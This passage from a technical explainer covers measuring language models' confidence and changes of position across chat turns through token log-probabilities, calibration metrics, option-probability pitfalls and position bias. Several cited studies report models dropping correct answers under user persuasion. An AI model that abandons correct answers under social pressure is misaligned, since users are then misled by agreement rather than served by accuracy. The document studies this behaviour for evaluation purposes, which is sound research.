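# Measuring a language model's confidence and changes of position across a conversation with token log-probabilities

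## What a token log-probability is and how a conversation changes it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before writing a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of that probability. A value of 0 means the token is certain, and more negative values mean it is less likely. Researchers use log-probabilities as a measure of how confident a model is in an answer or opinion, and compare them between turns of a conversation to see whether the model's position has changed. Most of this work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models have 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters and answer without writing out any reasoning first.

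A simpler method is to count how often a model's answers change. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), for example, counted how often GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted under persuasion and found rates as high as 72.7%. Counting works on any chat model, but it detects a change only when an answer flips. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B, kept their answers throughout 6,236 of 19,075 persuasion trials. A flip count records all of these trials as no change, even if the model was one message away from changing its answer.

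Token probabilities can reveal a drop in confidence that a transcript would not show because the model's answer stays the same. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models that take both images and text 920 questions about pictures, then argued for a wrong answer for up to four rounds. When InternVL3-8B kept giving the correct answer, the share of questions on which it gave that answer more than 99% probability fell from 84.9% before the persuasion to 38.8% after the fourth round.

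### From a chat to a probability

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, even though a chat window shows separate messages. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes the conversion. Software wraps each message in control tokens that mark who wrote it, joins the messages in order, and usually adds a cue that opens the assistant's reply. Without this cue, the model may continue the user's message. The control tokens differ even between models built on the same base, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. Every token probability depends on these control tokens as well as on the messages.

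A base model is trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. Instruction tuning trains the model further on text formatted as conversations, so that it answers a message instead of extending it.

Given the sequence so far, the network computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

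$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities or, under greedy decoding, takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the sequence and runs the network again to get the probabilities for the next token.

Suppose a model is about to answer a yes-or-no question and only three tokens have any real chance:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
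| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 2.0 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
| No | 1.0 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| Maybe | −1.0 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

Exponentiating a log-probability gives the probability, and dividing a probability $p$ by $1-p$ gives the odds. Here Yes has odds of about 2.4 to 1 against everything else. The log-odds of Yes over No are the difference between their log-probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits because the softmax denominator cancels. That difference is 1.0, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1. If only the logit of Maybe changes, these log-odds stay the same, although all three probabilities change.

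The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Length alone therefore makes long answers less probable than short ones. Researchers often correct for length by using the sequence likelihood, which is the exponential of the mean log-probability per token.

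*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the average log-probability of the top token at each step while GPT-OSS-120B worked on scientific tasks. The mean was −0.20 in workflow tasks such as molecular simulation and −0.27 in harder ones such as inferring a molecule's structure from its spectra. Exponentiating these means gives 0.82 and 0.76 per token. The averages cover nearly everything the model wrote, including wording and punctuation, so they are weak evidence about its confidence in any one conclusion.

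### What a new turn changes

Nothing in the network itself changes while someone talks to it. Its parameters, or weights, stay as training left them, and each turn only lengthens the text on which the next distribution depends. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, write the input at turn $t$ as a history of user messages $u$ and model responses $r$:

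$$h_t = \{(u_1, r_1), \ldots, (u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), u_t\}$$

At turn $t$ the model computes $p_\theta(w \mid h_t)$ for each possible next token $w$. The weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout the conversation, and only the history $h_t$ changes. *Layer of Truth* (2025) also measures a shift in belief, as the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of a false one, but there the researchers continue the model's pre-training on false text, which changes the weights, so the shift remains in the model. In an ordinary conversation the shift comes from the history, and an empty history removes it.

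In the same example, the user replies "I doubt it" and the researcher repeats the question. The logits are now 1.5 for Yes, 1.2 for No and −1.0 for Maybe. Greedy decoding still produces Yes, but the probability of Yes has dropped from 0.71 to 0.55, its log-probability from −0.35 to −0.60, and its log-odds over No from 1.0 to 0.3.

Because the weights are fixed, a researcher can also rerun a conversation with one message replaced and attribute the difference to that message. Tran (2026) did this in *Not One Belief* with models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. He kept the first turn and varied only the user's second message, which asked again, agreed, or called the answer wrong, with or without naming another answer. Without such a control, it is harder to tell what caused a change. Zhang, Ding and colleagues included the whole preceding chat at each round, so their figure for the fourth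 round reflects the combined effect of all the persuasive messages and the model's own earlier replies.

### Text the model wrote and text a researcher supplies

The easiest probabilities to collect are those of the tokens the model has just generated. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), which studies debates between several models, requested log-probabilities with each reply, searched the reply for the token that carried the final answer, and exponentiated that token's log-probability. If the search did not find the token, the paper recorded the value as missing. The models reasoned before they answered, so each value is the probability of the answer given that reasoning, and it tends to be high when the reasoning has just argued for that answer.

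The other method is to supply the text instead of sampling it. The researcher places a chosen answer after the conversation, runs the network over the whole sequence, and reads off the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. This works for any string, including one the model would never generate. Papers call the method teacher forcing or forced decoding. Tran used it to compute sequence likelihoods, placing the answer in the assistant's turn of the chat template.

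*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that when models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one under pressure, they gave the wrong answer a mean probability of 0.92. Someone who measures only the probability of the generated answer at each turn could therefore see high confidence before and after a complete reversal, because the two measurements are of different answers. Scoring the original answer at both turns would show the drop in its probability.

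The score of supplied text depends heavily on the text around it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scored answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in different contexts, keeping each answer and its correctness label fixed. The mean sequence likelihood was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question, and 0.732 when they were scored inside the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability that the guess was right. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the effect on the paper's comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence, while the position of the label "Answer:" made little difference.

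Part of the rise seems to occur because an answer scores higher under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang had each model answer the same question again under a different prompt, then compared the two answers. After the bare question, their scores differed by only 0.008 on average. Inside the best-guess prompt, the answer generated under that prompt scored 0.187 higher than the other. They conclude that there is no neutral context to use as a baseline. A comparison across turns therefore needs to keep the scored string and the instruction just before it constant, because a change in wording could otherwise be mistaken for a change of position.

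### Sampling temperature

The program can divide every logit by a positive number $T$, the sampling temperature, before applying the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. In the first example, $T = 0.5$ raises the probability of Yes from 0.71 to 0.88, and $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.55. The order of the tokens never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the larger logit larger. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reports that temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2 left the top answer unchanged in all 42 combinations of model and dataset, which the arithmetic guarantees.

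Temperature does change the sizes of the probabilities and log-odds. Log-odds scale by $1/T$, so a shift of 0.7 at $T = 1$ becomes 1.4 at $T = 0.5$. The same paper found that the new wrong answer had a probability above 0.9 in 77.1% of harmful flips. That percentage would be different at another temperature.

Whether a reported log-probability includes this rescaling depends on the software. According to the *v1 guide* for vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, the default values come from the model's raw output, before temperature or any penalty on particular tokens is applied. They can therefore differ from the probabilities used for sampling. Temperature still affects them indirectly in a conversation, because it influences which reply the model writes, and that reply becomes part of the history for every later turn.

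### Calibration and ranking

A probability of 0.7 on an answer is useful as a confidence only if it has some relation to being right, and there are two relations to check. The first is calibration: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

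$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The second is ranking, which AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

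Now take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three ways of attaching confidence to them:

| Score | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | all 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bunched high | all 0.98 | all 0.95 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Two-level | four at 0.8, two at 0.4 | one at 0.8, three at 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |

The constant score exactly matches the 60% accuracy but doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this degenerate case. The constant score's AUROC depends on how ties are counted. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives ties half credit, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines AUROC with a strict "greater than", which taken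 literally would make it 0.

The bunched score, by contrast, ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its mean confidence is 0.968 against an accuracy of 0.6. This gap doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 but whose AUROC can still be perfect.

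The two-level score is calibrated in both bins and ranks answers moderately well. Of the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it orders 12 correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

In real data too, AUROC can change while ECE stays nearly the same. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token score's mean ECE was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 inside the best-guess prompt, although the scores were mostly too low in one context and too high in the other. Mean AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, a large improvement in ranking that ECE did not show.

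ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so it is hard to compare across turns. If a user talks the model out of two of the six right answers while the constant confidence score stays at 0.6, ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured ECE at successive turns for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using sequence likelihood as the confidence. ECE rose from 6.4% at the first turn to 26.4% after one persuasive message, which left confidence well above accuracy. At least part of that increase comes from lost accuracy, because the model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

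## The probability of an answer option

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to fix the possible answers in advance. A researcher asks a question, lists the options with labels such as A and B, and ends the prompt where the answer is due. One run of the network then gives the probability of each label as the next token. Many experiments use MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, because researchers can check the probabilities against known right answers. The method also works for opinion questions, where each label stands for a survey response.

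### Raw and normalised probabilities

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.10. The other 0.60 goes to tokens that aren't labels, such as "The" or "Sure". The raw option probability of A is then 0.30. The normalised option probability divides this by the total for the set of valid labels $\mathcal{L}$:

$$p_{\text{norm}}(A) = \frac{P(A)}{\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell)} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75$$

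"Confidence in A" can mean the raw probability that the model writes A next, which is 0.30 here. It can also mean the normalised value of 0.75, the probability of A given that the model writes either A or B. The log-odds of A over B are ln 3, or about 1.10, in both cases, because normalising divides both probabilities by the same number.

The choice between raw and normalised probability matters when researchers compare turns. If a later message only makes the model reply more tersely, A might rise from 0.30 to 0.60 and B from 0.10 to 0.20. The raw probability of A doubles, but its normalised value stays at 0.75. The normalised value would also be 0.75 if A had 0.0003 and B had 0.0001, even though the model would then be almost certain to write something else. Reporting the total probability of the labels alongside the normalised value reveals such cases.

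The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed ECE with both raw and normalised probabilities for five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five benchmarks and five prompt wordings, with 500 questions for each combination. The two values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the 125 combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B classifying the sentiment of film reviews, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. The model classified most reviews correctly but gave the label tokens very little of its probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalised form for comparisons between studies and ask researchers to state which form they used.

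Normalising requires the probability of every label, but software often returns only the most likely tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options, that list contained every label for only 78.6% of questions. The missing labels had negligible probability, so leaving them out barely changed the normalised values, but a service that returns far fewer tokens could omit labels with higher probabilities.

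### Labels of several tokens and variant spellings

Letters are convenient answer labels because each is usually one token, while words are often split into several. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had Llama and Mistral models judge claims with the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES. Llama's tokenizer splits SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES". De Lima, Liu and Yang scored each label by summing its tokens' log-probabilities.

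The first token alone can indicate the wrong label. Suppose "S" has probability 0.50 and "REF" has 0.40. Many words start with "S", so perhaps only 70% of its probability continues into SUPPORTS, while 99% of the probability on "REF" continues into REFUTES. SUPPORTS then has probability 0.35 and REFUTES about 0.40, which reverses the order. De Lima and colleagues saw such disagreements in rare cases. The problem is worse for labels like "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", which share a first word.

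One answer can also have several spellings. "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space are different tokens, each with its own probability. The model can write only one of them next, so the probability of the answer is the sum of the three. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, the answer has a probability of 0.60 and a log-probability of −0.51. Adding the three log-probabilities would wrongly give −5.81, the log-probability of all three tokens in a row. The researcher also needs to merge the same variants of "No", or the comparison favours "Yes".

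The handling of the space before an answer letter affects both measured accuracy and calibration. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the natural next token is a letter with a leading space. Some researchers instead put the space in the prompt and read the bare letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Reading the space and letter as one token raised the accuracy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 61.5% to 63.9% and lowered its ECE from 2.6% to 0.5%. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B rose by more than 11%. Calibration sometimes got worse, as with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, whose ECE rose from 3.9% to 4.9%. Using one convention at the first turn and the other at a later turn would by itself introduce a difference of this size.

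### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the label's probability assumes that the model is about to give its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways this can fail. The model may begin with a preamble, such as "I believe the answer is A", so that its most likely first token isn't a label. Or its first token may look like a label but be an ordinary word, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C". Normalising the label probabilities hides the first problem and doesn't fix the second.

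In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most likely label differed from the answer the model went on to write. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families, and trained a classifier to extract the written answers. On MMLU, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41.0% when scored on its written answers and 34.9% when scored on its first tokens. On 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys, its mismatch rate was 66.2%. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the mismatch occurs in current models.

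Part of the mismatch came from refusals. Llama 2 7B declined to answer up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, but its label probabilities still gave a choice for each one. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt included the sample answer "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so the sample answer had mostly changed the first token.

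Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar failure in newer models when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. With a scorer that looked for the label at the start of the reply, measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was 10–20%, compared with 71–90% under the other prompts. When they added "Final answer:" after the same reasoning and made each model choose one letter, they recovered all of the lost accuracy on average.

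Prefilling makes the same fix without the reasoning. The researcher writes the start of the assistant's reply and reads the label probabilities after it. Cappelletti and colleagues used "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" with eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For four of them, the table shows how often the most likely token on MMLU was a valid label, along with adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE whose bins adjust to the data.

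| Model | Top token is a label, no prefix | With prefix | Calibration error, no prefix | With prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

The prefix worked almost perfectly for Llama-3.1-8B. It also raised the model's MMLU accuracy from 63.1% to 68.4% when the comparison included only the labels, while an instruction to answer with only an option had raised it to 63.7%. For Phi-4, though, the top token still wasn't a label on more than half of the questions, and on a benchmark of social situations Mistral-Nemo produced valid labels slightly less often with the prefix than without it. Researchers therefore need to check the share of valid labels for each model and dataset, even with a prefix.

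Prefilling also makes the probability conditional on the model having already started to answer. This is harmless for trivia, but on a sensitive opinion question the method can attribute a clear preference to a model that would have refused to answer in an actual chat.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Models also favour certain labels regardless of the answers next to them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of this bias as well established but its direction as disputed. It cites work in which models preferred certain letters more strongly than certain positions in the list, and other work that found a bias towards A in 43 models even after randomising the order of the options.

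*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests for position bias by moving the right answer to the same place in every MMLU question, first A, then B and so on, and comparing the accuracy of Qwen3 models. The letters stay in alphabetical order, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for whatever comes first. To separate the two, a test has to change the letters and the order independently.

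The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in different orders and average the results for each answer. For example, a model choosing between Paris and Rome might give Paris a probability of 0.80 when Paris is option A and 0.40 when it is option B, for an average of 0.60. A researcher can also average the log-odds of Paris over Rome, which are 1.39 and −0.41. Their mean is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. If the preference for A adds a fixed amount, here 0.90, to the log-odds of whichever answer is in that position, averaging the log-odds removes it exactly. A fixed preference would also cancel when a researcher subtracts the log-odds at one turn from those at another, as long as the options stay in the same order. The researcher has to test whether the preference stays fixed as the conversation grows.

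With $k$ options there are $k!$ possible orders. Cyclic permutation uses only $k$ of them, shifting the options one place each run until each has been in every position. Four options therefore need 4 runs instead of 24. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio-language models, notes that both cyclic permutation and using every order consistently reduce position bias but require extra computation. According to *GYROval*, telling the model that the options are in random order doesn't eliminate the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first.

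Averaging also hides how often the order mattered. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often in every position, the spread in how often a model selects each letter is the flip rate multiplied by the skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen answer changes with the order, and the skew is how strongly the answers to those questions favour particular letters. A flip rate of 10% with a skew of 0.4 gives the same spread as a flip rate of 40% with a skew of 0.1, although the second model's answers are much less stable. The paper uses models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It also cites Tamba's tests of four API-only models, which detected the bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A more accurate model could still have the bias, because its probabilities can move without changing the chosen answer.

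Some apparent letter preference comes from reading the first token when it doesn't match the written answer. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when the model always chooses the same one. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 for first tokens and 0.68 for written answers. For Mistral 7B, whose first tokens nearly always matched its written answers, it was 0.52 for both. The study also tested PriDe, which estimates the preference for each letter and removes it from the first-token probabilities. In the two models whose first tokens and written answers disagreed more than 50% of the time, the written answers were less biased than even the corrected probabilities. It therefore makes sense to fix the mismatch before correcting for option order.

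### Competition between wordings

When a question has no listed options, a researcher has to score the answers as text, and the probability of each answer is split among its different wordings. For example, a model might answer a question about the first US president with "Washington" 30% of the time, "George Washington" 25% and "Thomas Jefferson" 35%. "Thomas Jefferson" is the most probable string, although the model names Washington 55% of the time. Correcting for length doesn't help, because the answer's probability is still split among several strings.

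Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, say that a model needs to see the options before choosing because the same answer can have several names. Once the options are in the prompt, the letter B stands for Washington, whatever name the model might otherwise use. With this format, they found that Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated across a wide range of multiple-choice tasks. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

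Listing the options has its own drawback, because the model only has to compare them with each other. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", so the model also had to assess whether any of the other options was right. Accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. A normalised probability of 0.9 on A therefore means that A is much more likely than the other listed options, and it can be that high even when every option is wrong.

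### What post-training does to calibration

The well-calibrated models in those experiments were base models. Companies then apply post-training, which includes instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce replies that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the finding that these steps harm calibration on multiple-choice questions even when accuracy improves.

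A small calculation shows why the training objective could have this effect. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and A is the right answer to 70% of them. Pre-training rewards the log-probability of the correct token, so giving A a probability $p$ and B the rest earns on average

$$0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.7$, the calibrated value. If the model instead writes an answer and receives 1 point when it is right, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$. That is highest at $p = 1$. The best policy under this reward is to choose A every time, and its probability no longer carries any information about the other 30%.

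More recent models show the same loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions both with and without the chat template. This is the ECE of the option probabilities:

| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
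| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average and the chat template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from the training itself. Accuracy still rose for every model. Within each family, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one.

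The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. *Mind the Gap* also found higher ECE in the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but its value for the tuned Llama was 0.038, about a third of the 0.118 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured without a chat template. The two papers used different prompts and defined ECE differently. *Mind the Gap* counted only the probability of the chosen option, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the probabilities of all four. ECE also varied by model. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, the five main models answered only 16–29% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and their ECE ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had the highest ECE of any model in all three papers.

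The effect of post-training on calibration also depends on the method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which rewards the log-probability of the correct answer just as pre-training does, produced well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, both made calibration worse. These results fit the calculation above. Knowing only that a model is "instruction-tuned" is therefore not enough to predict how well calibrated it will be.

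*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that post-training can also break calibration when answers are grouped by meaning rather than identified by letter. With this grouping, base models of all sizes were well calibrated, including some below 1 billion parameters.

### Temperature scaling

A common repair is to divide the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, as in sampling. The difference is that the researcher chooses $T$ to make the probabilities match the accuracy:

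$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum covers the valid labels. To fit $T$, the researcher takes a set of $N$ questions with known answers $y_n$ and finds the value that makes those answers most probable:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_{y_n}(T)$$

The researcher then applies $T^*$ to other questions. For an overconfident model, $T^*$ is above 1. With two options, for example, a probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a $T^*$ of 2.5 gives 1.18, which is a probability of 0.76. The chosen option never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

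Kadavath and colleagues used this value of 2.5 on models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. The models had seemed badly calibrated, and this single adjustment largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can correct. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) treats miscalibration after tuning as a continuing problem and instead optimises calibration during supervised fine-tuning.

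A single temperature scales all the log-odds by the same factor. In the example with Paris and Rome, a temperature of 2 would halve the model's preference for the letter A, but it would also halve its preference for Paris, so the bias would be just as large relative to the preference for Paris. A single temperature also cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

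A temperature fitted to single questions may also stop calibrating the probabilities during a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured a sharp rise in ECE after one persuasive message. They used sequence likelihoods, but the same could happen to option probabilities. If a message lowers accuracy and leaves confidence high, the later turn needs a larger $T$ than the first. Fitting a new $T$ at each turn would restore calibration, but it would also rescale the log-odds by a different amount each time, so a change in scale could look like a change in the model's position.

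## Probabilities of free-text answers and of the model's own verdict on them

Most answers in a conversation are phrases or paragraphs, so the researcher has to combine the log-probabilities of several tokens into one number. Suppose a model answers in three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Their product is 0.68, the probability that the model writes exactly this string. The three log-probabilities add up to −0.380 and have a mean of −0.127, so the sequence likelihood is 0.88:

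$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right) = (0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95)^{1/3} = 0.88$$

Here $x$ is the context, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $N$ is the number of tokens. The names of these quantities vary between papers. For example, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) call the product the "sequence likelihood" in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The first quantity is the probability of one particular wording and the second is an average probability per token, so neither is the probability that the answer is true.

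### Length normalisation

At the same average per token, a thirty-token answer would have a probability of only 0.02. A raw sum of log-probabilities can therefore reflect little more than length. In *CIG*, for example, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) asked people to rate how much each spoken contribution to a debate or community meeting advanced the discussion. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the summed negative log-probability of the words and at 0.70 with the number of tokens.

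Dividing by length removes this penalty, but predictable words can then hide a doubtful one. For example, nine tokens of a ten-token sentence might each have a probability of 0.99, while the tenth, the name that answers the question, has 0.30. The product is 0.27, but the sequence likelihood is 0.88, the same as for the three-token answer, despite the doubtful name.

Kuhn and colleagues note that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. They interpret it as assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones, which is roughly true for some tasks and false for others. In their experiments, it had a large effect on CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage and the answers vary in length, and no effect on TriviaQA, where the right answer is usually a word or two. They used OPT base models of up to 30 billion parameters, released in 2022.

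If a researcher scores the same string at every turn, normalising by length only divides each change in log-probability by a constant. Normalising matters more when the researcher compares two answers of different lengths.

### Token entropy

Sequence likelihood uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_w p(w \mid s_{<t}, x)\,\ln p(w \mid s_{<t}, x)$$

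The entropy $H_t$ is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the first yes-or-no example, where Yes had a probability of 0.705, the entropy is 0.71 whichever token the model writes, while the log-probability depends on that token. Mean token entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the tokens of the answer.

Calculating entropy exactly requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, not only of the most likely tokens. Entropy also doesn't indicate which answer the model favors. If a model moves from 90% Yes and 10% No to 10% Yes and 90% No, its entropy is 0.33 nats before and after the reversal. Entropy can therefore supplement the probability of a fixed answer, but not replace it, for detecting a change of position.

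### Which tokens to count

Suppose a model replies "The answer is Canberra." and its tokens have these probabilities: "The" 0.60, "answer" 0.95, "is" 0.99, "Can" 0.45, "berra" 0.99 and the full stop 0.90. The confidence score depends on which of them the researcher includes:

| Tokens counted | Sequence likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| First token | 0.60 |
| Last token | 0.90 |
| All six | 0.78 |
| "Can" and "berra" | 0.67 |

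Only the last row is about the city. Even there, the near-certain second half of the name raises the score from 0.45 to 0.67.

For short factual answers, software can usually find the token where the answer begins. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, skipped a list of fillers such as "The", "answer", "is" and punctuation marks, then read the probability of the next token. They checked outputs by hand and judged this method good enough.

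An argument several sentences long has no single answer token whose probability can serve as a measure of confidence. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, looked for a substitute. They had GPT-4o-mini debate student essays, with an Advocate describing each essay's strengths and a Skeptic its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then rated each argument on instruction-following, quality of justification and use of evidence. To find the statistic that best tracked these ratings, the researchers computed the mean, median, range and other statistics of the log-probabilities over the first few tokens, the last few and the whole argument.

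The range over the first three tokens was the best predictor of the Skeptic's ratings on both sets of essays, and of the Advocate's on one. On the other set, the median over the whole argument best predicted the Advocate's ratings, so the results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that early tokens were consistently the best predictor. Even the best statistics had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.39 with the ratings. Severe failures, such as invented evidence, were easier to detect in the Advocate's arguments (AUROC 0.85 on one set and 0.76 on the other) than in the Skeptic's (about 0.63).

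This is hard to read as support for early-token *confidence*. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability among the three tokens, so it measures how much they vary, not how high they are. Picking the best of many statistics after seeing the results also tends to overstate the correlations. GPT-5-mini gave 93.1% of arguments full marks for evidence, so the ratings varied little. They also measure how good an argument looked to another model, not whether it was correct. In a chat, the first three tokens may just be "You're right" or "Great question".

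### Scoring prewritten replies

Opinions raise a further difficulty because two replies can express the same view with hardly a word in common. One solution is to write one reply for each view in advance and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The researcher scores each reply separately, as if the model had written it, without including the other replies in the prompt.

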